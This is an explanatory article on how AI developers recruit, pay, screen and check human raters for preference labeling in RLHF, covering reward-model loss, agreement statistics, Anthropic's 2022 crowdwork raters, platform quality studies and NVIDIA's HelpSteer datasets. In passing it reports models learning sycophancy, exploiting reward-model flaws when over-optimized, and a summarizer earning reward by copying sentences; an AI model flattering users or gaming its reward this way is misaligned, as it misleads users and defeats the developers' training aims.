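# Recruiting and screening raters for preference labeling

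## What preference raters do and how they enter a training pipeline

Preference labeling means comparing an AI model's responses to the same prompt and marking the better one. Companies that build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude pay people, called raters, to do this, then train later versions of the assistant on the raters' choices. Each recorded choice is a preference label.

The labels are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model's initial training teaches it to predict the next word of a text, which isn't enough to make it answer questions well. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest version of RLHF in four steps. First, raters rank several of the model's outputs. Second, where more than one rater judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority. Third,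 the developer fits a second model, called a reward model, to the rankings so that it can score any output. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

Developers ask raters to compare responses because nobody knows how to write "helpful" as a formula, and because people who could not write a good answer can often still recognize one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes the second reason as a core intuition behind the method.

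### One comparison, from prompt to label

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. The developer has the model answer twice. One short response warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it, and suggests asking a pharmacist. The other is longer, warmer and neatly formatted, and assures the user that the combination is fine. A rater reads the prompt, works out what the user wanted, reads both responses and picks one.

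Real tasks are variations on this pattern. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation by the news site 404 Media, describes how OpenAI's contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarize what they think the user is asking for, then rate and critique a set of responses. The raters for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, ranked four to nine responses at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) explains that ranking made it faster to collect comparisons, since ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie.

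Much of the rater's judgment is lost at this stage. Before training, Anthropic, like most developers, reduced the eight-point scale to a binary choice between the two responses. The preferred response also isn't necessarily good. Lambert points out that it is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. The rater comparing the ibuprofen answers also didn't write the question, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that a rater's interpretation can differ from what the user meant.

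### From label to reward model

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. For one comparison, with prompt *x*, preferred response *y_w* and rejected response *y_l*, training tries to make this quantity small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula is based on Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistical model, in which the gap between two scores determines the probability that a person picks one item over the other. The loss depends only on that gap, and it falls as the reward model scores the rater's choice further above the rejected response. It does not take into account whether the chosen response was true or why the rater liked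 it.

Suppose the reward model initially gives both ibuprofen answers the same score. The gap is 0, the predicted probability is 50%, and the loss is about 0.69. If the rater picks the short, accurate answer, the update raises that answer's score and lowers the other's. Because the same weights produce every score, the update also slightly raises the scores of other responses that resemble the chosen one, even on prompts no rater has seen. If the rater had picked the long, reassuring answer, the update would have been just as large in the opposite direction.

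How much a label changes the reward model depends on how far the label departs from the model's prediction. Once the model scores the accurate answer 2 points above the other, it gives that answer an 88% chance of being preferred. Another label in favor of the accurate answer then has a loss of 0.13 and barely changes the model, while a label against it has a loss of 2.13 and produces a correction about seven times as strong. A careless click on an easy comparison therefore disrupts the model more than a careful click helps it.

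Over many labels, the scores settle where the pushes from individual labels balance. If seven raters in ten prefer the long answer, the loss is lowest when that answer scores about 0.85 higher than the other, the natural logarithm of 7/3. The score gap is then the logarithm of the odds that a rater from this group would choose one response over the other.

Raters take no part in the final stage of training. In InstructGPT's final stage, the model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the model to raise the scores. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model optimized too hard against a reward model learns to exploit the reward model's flaws. Even with this penalty, optimization tends to exaggerate raters' preferences. The algorithm favors whatever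 scores higher, so a preference held by seven in ten raters can become something the assistant does nearly all the time.

### Why it matters who the raters are

A reward model learns whatever patterns its raters share, including their mistakes, because the training loss cannot distinguish mistakes from knowledge.

Scattered rater errors tend to narrow the score gap between two responses, while errors that many raters share can reverse their order. Suppose 100 raters who know the right answer about ibuprofen compare an accurate response with a wrong one, but 20 of them click without reading. About ten of those 20 will pick the accurate response by luck, so it still wins 90 to 10. Now suppose all 100 raters read carefully, but 60 mistake a confident tone for accuracy. The wrong response wins 60 to 40, and collecting ten times as many labels from similar raters would only reinforce the wrong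 ordering in the reward model.

The second kind of error is common in practice. Lambert lists a preference for longer answers, certain formatting, responses that open well, and sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement with whatever the user already believes. Developers can spot length and formatting biases fairly easily and correct for them in training. Sycophancy is harder, since it comes from a human weakness that few people would think to mention in the instructions to raters. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert also includes the rater's psychology and culture, and the interface the rater used, among the things a single reward score compresses.

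Ouyang and colleagues tested how much a reward model's accuracy depends on the particular raters it was trained on. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four, and tested them on the fifth, rotating through all five. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, so only about three points depended on having trained on the same people. But all five groups belonged to the team OpenAI had hired, so a taste shared by the whole team would also carry over and look like good generalization. The paper describes InstructGPT as aligned to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly its raters and researchers. OpenAI had picked the roughly 40 raters partly with a screening test.

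### Measuring agreement

Preference labels rarely come with an answer key, so researchers choosing among raters usually score them by agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response. Researchers can also compare a rater's choices with answers they fixed in advance, called gold labels. The agreement rate then measures how often the rater makes the same choices as the researchers.

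Raw agreement flatters everybody, because two people flipping coins agree on half of all two-way comparisons. Chance-corrected agreement subtracts what guessing would produce. Its best-known form is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p_o* is the agreement rate and *p_e* is the rate one would expect if each person chose at random while keeping their own overall habits. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

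Take ten comparisons, with a researcher's gold labels on one side and a candidate's choices on the other:

| | Candidate picks first response | Candidate picks second response |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher picks first response | 5 | 1 |
| Researcher picks second response | 1 | 3 |

The two raters agreed on eight of ten comparisons, so *p_o* is 0.80. Each picked the first response six times. By chance they would both pick it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and both reject it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so *p_e* is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

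The correction matters most when choices are lopsided. If the two had both picked the first response in eight comparisons and disagreed on the other two, each picking the first response once, their agreement rate would still be 80%. But each would have picked the first response nine times out of ten, so chance would predict 82% agreement and kappa would be slightly below zero. A candidate who nearly always clicks the left-hand box could produce that record. Ten comparisons are also far too few to judge anyone by, since changing one answer would move the agreement rate by ten points.

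The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group of held-out raters, whose labels OpenAI used only to check its results, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing text, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. People trying to do the same job therefore disagree on roughly one comparison in four, and a reward model that predicts its raters' choices 72% of the time matches them about as often as they match each other. If choices fell evenly between the two responses, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

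Agreement between raters measures consistency, so two raters who are both misled by the confident ibuprofen answer agree perfectly. Exposing an error they share requires an outside standard, such as a gold label. A researcher can look up the answer to the ibuprofen question. But Lambert's lecture opens by asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and a gold label for that question would record the researcher's taste. A candidate who failed on it would only have shown different taste.

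### What human labels are still for in 2026

Preference labels are no longer the only source of reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer against a known solution or a test. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as explicit criteria that a language model checks one at a time before the results are combined into a single score. Language models also make many comparisons themselves, which is called AI feedback. *JudgmentBench* (2026) still counts preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

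The leading labs still pay people for this work. Cox found OpenAI hiring hundreds of contractors to review prompts, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from talking about itself as if it were human. Eight days later, Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) put the company's wider contractor workforce at "thousands and thousands". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" as work done by people it engages through data platforms. It is unclear how much of the final training signal comes from these workers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could mean choices by humans or by models, and Lambert writes that outsiders do not know the balance between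 the two in the latest systems.

Human labels also reach models indirectly. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers image generation and similar tasks, starts from pairs with a preference label, has a model draft five candidate rubrics for each pair, and checks whether each rubric supports the original choice. If the rater chose wrongly, a rubric must support the wrong choice to be accepted. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model instead of buying new labels. This saves money, but the developer has no say in whose preferences shaped the borrowed model.

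More labels can still improve results, at least where taste matters a lot. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared reward models for an image generator fitted to roughly 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 human votes, with the rest of the training held constant. The final image generator improved with each increase. It is less clear whether the same holds for a chat assistant answering medical questions, where the limit may be what the voters know.

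Businesses also buy preference comparisons to evaluate models. Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of starting to sell these tests to businesses, according to Lambert's lecture. Labs now spend more of their human-data budgets on people who write prompts and difficult tasks, which has pushed hiring toward credentialed experts.

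### How a developer decides whose labels count

InstructGPT's raters came through Upwork, an open marketplace where the client picks individual workers and runs the task itself, and through Scale AI, a managed vendor that recruits raters and sells their labor. A company can also employ raters directly. The source determines, among other things, who hears about the job and how much the developer learns about the people doing it.

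Before doing any paid production work, a candidate may have to pass a qualification test or complete a trial task, which is a small batch of realistic comparisons. Many developers also screen for agreement, admitting the candidates whose choices best match the researchers' own. Coyne treats selection as a design decision that includes whether to remove a rater for too many unexpected responses, a question that seldom gets an explicit answer.

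A good screening score is of little use if someone else earned it, so developers and vendors check that raters are who they claim to be and make their own judgments rather than using a chatbot. These checks have to continue after admission, since someone else can take over an account and raters' habits can change.

Raters who pass screening need training. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters an onboarding process, detailed written instructions for each task and a shared chat room for questions. Calibration, in which raters get feedback and discuss disputed cases, brings their judgments closer to a common standard. It has to be repeated over a long project because raters' criteria shift gradually and unintentionally. Retention also matters, because when experienced raters quit, the developer has to find, test and train replacements, and the reward model then learns from a different group of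 people.

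## Hiring raters individually through crowdwork platforms

A crowdwork platform such as Upwork supplies a pool of workers and handles payment for a fee, leaving the rest of the hiring to the client. For most of the history of preference labeling, the best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which opened in 2005 and closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026). Clients can still hire in a similar way on Upwork and on Prolific, which caters mainly to academic studies. Most of the published evidence about this kind of hiring comes from MTurk, as does most of Anthropic's early preference data.

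### Posting a task and choosing who may take it

An MTurk client posted a batch of small tasks with a description and a price. The batch appeared on the dashboard of every worker who met the client's conditions, and workers took tasks until none were left. Prolific works similarly. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) describes participants choosing from a list that gives each study's content, length and pay. The client therefore controls who is eligible, but eligible raters decide whether to take part, and the pool can change without the client doing anything. Prolific's pool changed in 2021 after a blogger recommended the site to an audience of mostly young women.

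The standard filters are crude. A client can require workers to live in a particular country, to have completed a minimum number of approved tasks, and to have an approval rate (the share of their past submissions that clients accepted) above some threshold. Social scientists commonly required 100 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate.

MTurk had two further filters, the Masters qualification and custom qualifications. Amazon gave the Masters qualification to workers whom its statistical monitoring had identified as high performers. According to *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025), access to Masters cost an extra 5% of the worker's reward, on top of a standard fee of 40% for all but the smallest batches. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) describes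 a custom qualification as a private score from 0 to 100 that a client could assign to particular workers and then use to decide who was eligible for later tasks. Clients could therefore build a standing team of workers based on their own opinion of each person's work.

MTurk clients paid per task, while Upwork clients can easily pay by the hour. Per-task pay rewards speed. At 60 cents a comparison, a rater who spends two minutes on each one earns $18 an hour, and a rater who spends one minute earns $36. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but the client then has to worry about slow work.

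Clients can also pay bonuses. In Huang and colleagues' survey of MTurk workers, which had 148 usable responses, 73% said that bonuses made them try harder, and 49% said the same of higher ordinary pay. Some said a bonus motivated them only if they trusted the client to pay it. On average, the workers wanted about $14 an hour to take a task. One worker said that very high pay made people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others took the rest.

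### How Anthropic recruited its raters in 2022

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documentation for six families of language models and found only limited detail on how companies select and train raters. An exception is an early Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which explains how the company found its raters, what it paid them for and which checks it decided not to use.

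At each turn of a conversation with a model, a rater wrote a message, read two responses and picked one to continue with. In the helpfulness task, raters asked for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the better response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the worse response. The datasets contained about 162,000 comparisons in total. Because raters wrote their own prompts, the data depended on their imagination as well as their judgment.

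Anthropic started by inviting US-based MTurk workers with the Masters qualification. It had also tried the general and international MTurk population, where spot checks suggested considerably lower quality, although the researchers did not study the difference systematically. Roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, so the researchers evaluated only those workers, reading their conversations and judging mainly how sophisticated and varied they were. They put the workers they liked on a list of "select" workers and banned a few whose work was very poor.

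The company then hired more people through Upwork, with similarly light vetting. The select group had around 30 people, about half from each platform, and was mostly white and college-educated. They regularly received high-priority tasks and talked with the researchers every day on Slack, where the researchers announced tasks, gave guidance and discussed difficult cases. A larger group of MTurk Masters did mostly harmlessness tasks on a less regular schedule.

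Anthropic tried to pay all its raters well above California's minimum wage. When some models responded more slowly, raters pointed out that they were earning less for their time, and the company raised the pay per task. It also paid frequent bonuses to MTurk workers who ran into technical problems, since workers paid per task earn nothing while the software is broken.

Within the select group, MTurk workers produced 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week, though they made up only about half of the group. The average MTurk worker therefore supplied roughly four to six times as many labels as the average Upwork hire. Bai and colleagues attribute this to MTurk workers opting in to more work and to payment per task, which encouraged quicker conversations. A reward model's training loss is computed over labels regardless of who supplied them, so those 15 or so MTurk workers had far more influence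 on the model than the Upwork hires. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but most of the data came from MTurk.

### Why Anthropic did not filter on agreement

Anthropic did not select raters by how often they agreed with its researchers or with each other, partly because Bai and colleagues conjectured that raters who wrote well and had more interesting conversations would tend to judge responses better. Reading someone's conversations was simpler than measuring the quality of their labels. The researchers also hoped that a large and varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller one that they had checked and filtered more carefully.

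The second reason was practical. The usual method requires many raters to label the same items, some of which have gold labels. Anthropic's raters were each having a different conversation, so the company tried asking them to review one another's. Raters who discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because it was harder to decide between the two responses in more sophisticated conversations. An agreement filter would therefore have favored a rater who asked for the capital of France over one who asked for help with a complicated tax return. The models also changed frequently, so scores from different weeks were not comparable.

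Finally, the researchers considered using people's performance as reviewers to estimate how well they wrote conversations. These scores matched the researchers' own spot checks poorly. Bai and colleagues treat this as a problem with the scores, but it could equally mean that good writers were not especially good judges, which would undermine the conjecture the researchers had used to pick raters. They did not report whether the select workers' choices were better than anyone else's.

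The researchers measured agreement afterwards on about 320 comparisons, and chose the same response as the raters about 63% of the time. If choices were evenly split between the two responses, that would be a kappa of 0.26. The researchers called this agreement poor compared with similar projects. The figure is not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%, which measured agreement among raters, on different material. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set.

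The reward model was useful even though agreement with individual raters was low. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, probably because training on many people's labels averages out some of their mistakes. The reward model also chose the intended response 86% of the time on comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had prepared earlier to represent helpful, honest and harmless behavior. Another group had reported an average of 75% for humans on the same test.

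The preference model's worst errors were about honesty. In three cases it confidently preferred a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. One such answer, about US presidential elections, gave the wrong number of electors. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model misjudged these examples partly because people had written them, while its training data contained only model-written responses. The raters also often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful".

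Anthropic's experience shows that a developer can get a useful assistant without choosing raters for agreement. It doesn't show whether choosing them that way would have helped, because Anthropic never trained a second model on labels from such raters. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, a review of research on labeling, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) lend some support to the company's doubts by noting that agreement is not necessarily meaningful when the task is to state a preference.

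### How the platforms compare

In the most useful independent comparison, *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) gave the same survey to roughly 500 to 650 US adults from each of MTurk, Prolific, CloudResearch, Qualtrics and their own university's pool of psychology students. In this study, CloudResearch recruited from MTurk but applied its own quality filters. Qualtrics recruits through other firms' panels. Participants from MTurk, CloudResearch and Prolific needed at least 100 completed surveys and a 95% approval rate.

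Douglas and colleagues counted respondents as high-quality only if they passed at least four of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, gave sensible or blank answers to an open question and said at the end that their data were good. Respondents from the four paid sources also had to have a unique IP address and location.

| Source | High-quality respondents | Cost per high-quality respondent |
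|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 67.9% | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch | 62.0% | $2.00 |
| Qualtrics | 53.2% | $8.17 |
| Student pool | 52.8% | $0 |
| MTurk | 26.4% | $4.36 |

MTurk had the lowest fees of the paid sources but cost more than twice as much as Prolific for each usable respondent. Its score is less bad than it looks, though, because more than 98% of its participants passed an arithmetic check and about 94% followed an instruction to select a particular answer. Many failed other checks because they shared a location with someone else, which only 10% of Prolific's participants did, or because they admitted that their data were poor.

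The CloudResearch result suggests that filtering within MTurk made a large difference. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) tested this directly, although some of the team worked for CloudResearch. The company had vetted about 165,000 MTurk workers using its own test questions, technical signs of fraud and reports from researchers. It approved about 100,000 and blocked the rest. Hauser and colleagues recruited 300 people from each list and another 300 with only the ordinary filters.

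Approved workers answered an average of 5.25 of six reading questions correctly, compared with 4.61 for the ordinary sample and 3.57 for blocked workers. When asked what they would pay for a soda, 3% of approved workers gave an implausible figure of more than $20, compared with 19% of the ordinary sample and 36% of blocked workers. The vetting clearly predicted how careful workers were. Simply tightening the standard filters has limits, since the study found that fewer than 3,500 people on the whole platform had both 1,000 completed tasks and a 99% approval rate.

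By 2024 the usual filter had stopped working. Shimoni and Axelrod recruited 1,331 MTurk workers in two experiments and compared those recruited with no required qualifications, those with an approval rate of at least 95%, and Masters. Their questionnaire asked each item twice in different words and included five trick items, such as whether a person diagnosed with cancer was likely to feel glad.

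Fewer than 20% of workers in either of the first two groups answered all five trick items correctly, while at least 90% of Masters did. In the first experiment, the correlation between a worker's answers to the original and reworded items averaged about 0.7 for Masters and 0.11 for workers with no required qualifications. Requiring a 95% approval rate made no significant difference.

Workers told Huang and colleagues that Amazon had not awarded the Masters qualification since 2019. If this was right, clients who required it, as Anthropic had, were choosing from a shrinking group of long-time workers. Shimoni and Axelrod could not tell how many Masters remained beyond the 161 they recruited.

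*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), the latest comparison, found an even wider gap, with signs of chatbot use in 84% of MTurk participants and 8% of Prolific participants. Both groups were filtered for a US location and an approval rate above 98%. The study included only about 50 people from each platform, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) is closer to preference labeling than the studies of survey attention, because its participants compared video clips with one another. It ran the same test five times each on MTurk and Prolific, with new participants each time. The MTurk participants had already passed vetting in a longer study, while the Prolific participants only had to live in the US and have 500 submissions with 98% approval. Results were about equally reproducible on the two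 platforms, and the platforms' scores for individual clips correlated at 0.94. Prolific had many more eligible people.

A carefully chosen MTurk crowd could match Prolific's ordinary one, which suggests that vetting mattered more than the platform. However, Prolific participants gave significantly lower scores to videos that froze. Although each group's results were stable, separate reward models trained on the two groups' choices would have learned different penalties for freezing.

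### What an approval rate measures

Platform reputation fails as a screen because clients almost never reject work. Clients rejected only 0.5% of 40 million MTurk submissions made through CloudResearch, according to an analysis cited by Hauser and colleagues, and nearly half of the researchers using the service had never rejected any. By comparison, estimates of careless responding in surveys usually fall between 8% and 12%.

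If 10% of those submissions were careless, clients rejected at most one in 20 of the careless ones. At that rate, a worker who clicked at random through every task would keep an approval rate of about 95%, enough to pass the most common filter.

Clients have good reasons for being lenient. Checking work takes time, and many university ethics boards do not allow researchers to withhold payment. Clients who reject a lot of work also get a bad reputation among workers, some of whom will then avoid their tasks. On MTurk, Amazon automatically approved any submission that the client had not reviewed within 30 days.

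Raising the approval-rate threshold mostly penalizes new workers. A worker with one rejection in 50 tasks has a 98% approval rate and fails a 99% filter, while a worker with 40 rejections in 5,000 tasks passes. Huang and colleagues recommended 98% as a compromise, partly because it was the median threshold workers considered reasonable. But the MTurk participants in *A Penny for Your Prompts* had all passed a 98% filter.

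Approval rates would be a weak guide to preference judgment even if clients rejected every careless submission. A client can see that a worker left a box empty or finished impossibly fast, but it usually can't tell that a worker chose the wrong response, because it has no gold label to compare the choice with. The worker's record also mixes surveys, data collection and content moderation with any preference labeling. To find out how someone judges responses, a client has to review that person's judgments or pay a vendor to do it.

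## Buying labels from managed vendors

A managed vendor assigns the labeling work and checks it, so the client does not have to identify careful raters on a marketplace itself. However, the client does not choose the people whose preferences its reward model will learn, and most of what it knows about them comes from the vendor.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an early case of buying labels from a vendor. OpenAI bought comparisons from Scale AI to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize text. OpenAI's software sent Scale a text with four possible responses and got back the number of the one a rater had picked.

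### From specification to delivery

The client starts by writing a specification. OpenAI's consisted of short instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. For Reddit posts, the instructions defined a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that included information not in the post. They did not mention summaries that just copied sentences from the post, which mattered later.

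Specifications have since grown much longer. NVIDIA has bought three sets of labels from vendors and released them publicly under the name HelpSteer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents the third set. Raters had to score each response on five scales, justify the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, then choose between the two responses and explain the choice. They also had to flag certain kinds of prompt instead of judging them, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice. A rater who followed these guidelines would have skipped the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, so a reward model trained on this dataset would have learned nothing from that question.

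Before the vendor assigns raters, the client can set requirements for them. NVIDIA required raters for its third dataset to have a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering work experience for code, and fluency in the language used for non-English tasks.

The vendor then recruits the raters. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how Scale recruited about 200 raters in the US for NVIDIA's first dataset. Candidates completed preliminary assignments, including an English assessment. Those who qualified took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Scale decided who passed, though NVIDIA knew how many raters it had, where they lived and what they had passed.

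In 2019, Scale staffed OpenAI's labeling through a more layered process, which clients did not see. It taught the task to a small group of trusted raters and had them label a large number of items. Items that several of them agreed on became benchmarks. Scale then mixed the benchmarks into the work of a larger group of freelancers, tracked how each freelancer did on them, and removed those who did badly. The software adjusted how many benchmarks each freelancer saw based on its calculated confidence in that freelancer.

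The freelancers were therefore judged by OpenAI's standard only indirectly. The researchers explained the task to the trusted raters, and everyone else was tested against the answers those raters agreed on. Scale only sometimes checked the results against a few of the researchers' own gold labels. If the trusted raters had misunderstood the instructions, a freelancer who understood them would have scored worse than one who made the same mistake.

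Raters may also know little about the client. Many of Scale's raters work through Outlier, a platform it launched in 2023. Nieman Lab, a Harvard journalism publication, found reporters with more than a decade of experience among Outlier's hourly workers. These workers write test prompts and grade the accuracy and grammar of responses for clients such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Outlier can compare a rater's work across projects, but each client sees only the work done on its own projects.

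A pilot batch then shows whether the raters have understood the specification. The first labels for NVIDIA's second dataset served as a pilot, and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.169 for coherence. Agreement on coherence was low partly because nearly all the responses were coherent, and lopsided scores push kappa down. But the guidelines also left questions open, such as whether a response was incoherent if it contradicted an earlier turn, and how to score helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. NVIDIA and Scale settled these cases during the project. To tell whether disagreement comes from a vague instruction or a few bad raters, the client needs the vendor to attach an anonymous rater number to each label.

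The vendor then reviews the labels. In the first two HelpSteer datasets, at least two people reviewed each label, in addition to automated checks. This should catch careless work, but the reviewers also work for the vendor, and when one overrules a rater on a matter of taste, the client receives the reviewer's preference recorded as the rater's.

Finally, the client accepts the delivery, filters it or sends it back. NVIDIA ran its own quality checks after Scale's. A client's checks are weak for preference labels because honest people often disagree. Suppose a client's researchers relabel part of a delivery, and they would agree with attentive raters 73% of the time. If one label in ten is a random click, agreement falls only to 70.7%, and the client would have to relabel about 1,500 comparisons to reliably tell that drop from chance. The vendor's hidden benchmarks can expose a random clicker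 much sooner, so the vendor is usually better placed than the client to find bad raters.

### What OpenAI missed in 2019

When Scale's raters compared summaries for OpenAI, they preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. OpenAI didn't notice in time to discourage this. Hidden benchmarks might not have helped, because if trusted raters had used the same shortcut, the benchmark answers would have reflected it.

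The researchers later labeled a sample themselves and matched Scale's raters on less than half of these four-way choices, though they agreed with one another much more often. They also warned against using the same vendor's raters for both training and evaluation, since raters who rewarded a shortcut in training will probably reward it again in the evaluation.

OpenAI was retraining its reward model while labels arrived, so by the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels had already gone into training. Sometimes no one noticed a drop in quality until a training run was over. The researchers recommended collecting labels in batches instead, which gives the vendor time to check them before the client uses them.

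The most striking failure was a software bug that reversed the reward. The instructions told raters to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that letting any rater halt training could have prevented it. Anthropic's raters talked with researchers on Slack every day, so they could at least have reported such a problem.

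### NVIDIA's three datasets

The HelpSteer series shows how one client's label buying changed over about two years. The last row of the table below gives the number of labels kept after filtering, per rater.

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Vendor | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI and Translated |
| Raters | About 200, all in the US | About 1,000, all in the US | Over 6,400, in 77 countries and regions |
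| Raters per item | 1 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Items kept | 37,120 scored responses | 21,362 scored responses | 40,476 comparisons |
| Labels kept per rater | About 186 | About 64 | About 19 |

Only the third dataset consists of preference labels in the strict sense. In the first, a rater scored each response on its own from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the second, a rater scored two responses to the same prompt one after the other, which made the scores easier to compare and discouraged sloppy work.

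NVIDIA moved to several raters per response because its early tests suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training. Three raters scored each response in HelpSteer2. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, Scale brought in two more, and the dataset kept the labels of the three who agreed most. Scale also discarded labels from raters it considered "untrusted" and from those who consistently disagreed with others. NVIDIA then dropped the roughly 10% of responses on which the remaining raters were still more than two points apart. Together, the two companies discarded about half of all the labels.

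Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706 after the clearer guidelines and Scale's removals, and to 0.791 after NVIDIA's final cut. Clearer guidelines and the removal of careless raters can make the judgments better, but deleting the items that raters disagree about raises agreement even if nobody judges any better.

In HelpSteer3, raters chose a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. NVIDIA again kept the three closest answers and excluded a comparison if those three differed by more than two points. But any five answers on this scale include at least three on the same side, and answers on the same side can't differ by more than two points. A comparison that went to five raters would therefore always pass, even if all five clicked at random, as long as none of them marked both responses as invalid. NVIDIA reports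 chance-corrected agreement of 0.89 for the dataset and credits strict recruitment, quality control and this filtering. Because the filter alone would make random clicks look fairly consistent, the figure is weak evidence of how good the raters were.

The filtered data trained good reward models. NVIDIA trained the same base model on several datasets and measured how often each resulting model scored the better of two responses higher on RewardBench, a standard test. Accuracy was 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 73.9% with the data Anthropic collected through MTurk and Upwork, and 66.1% with the first HelpSteer. The first HelpSteer's raters had passed a course and a test, so screening raters was not enough to produce a good dataset. But the datasets also differed in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the raters' tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the value of extra raters or stricter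 filtering.

As NVIDIA hired more raters, each did fewer comparisons, which made individual raters harder to judge. With 19 comparisons and a true agreement rate of 73%, a rater's measured rate would typically be off by about ten points. A client could not fairly drop someone on that evidence, but a vendor can combine it with the rater's benchmark results and past projects.

### Two vendors, two habits

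For HelpSteer3, Scale supplied the raters for general questions, science and code in English, while Translated, a translation company, supplied those for 13 other languages. The entry conditions affected where the raters came from. For general questions, 57% were in the US, 17% in the UK and 11% in Canada. For code, where NVIDIA had asked for software engineers, 25% were in the US, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt.

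The two vendors' raters also used the scale differently. Scale's raters tended to say that one response was clearly better, and their labels clustered around −2 and 2. Translated's raters hedged more, and their labels clustered around zero after NVIDIA averaged the three it kept. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, or that the prompts in other languages may have been easier, making the two responses closer in quality.

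The evidence is mixed on whether the hedged labels reflect the vendors' habits or the material. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and an earlier NVIDIA preference dataset built mostly on ShareGPT also had hedged labels. But the code prompts came from ShareGPT too, and Scale's raters judged those decisively. NVIDIA could not separate the two explanations because the two groups of raters never labeled the same comparisons. Sending both vendors the same batch, in a language both groups spoke, would have helped considerably.

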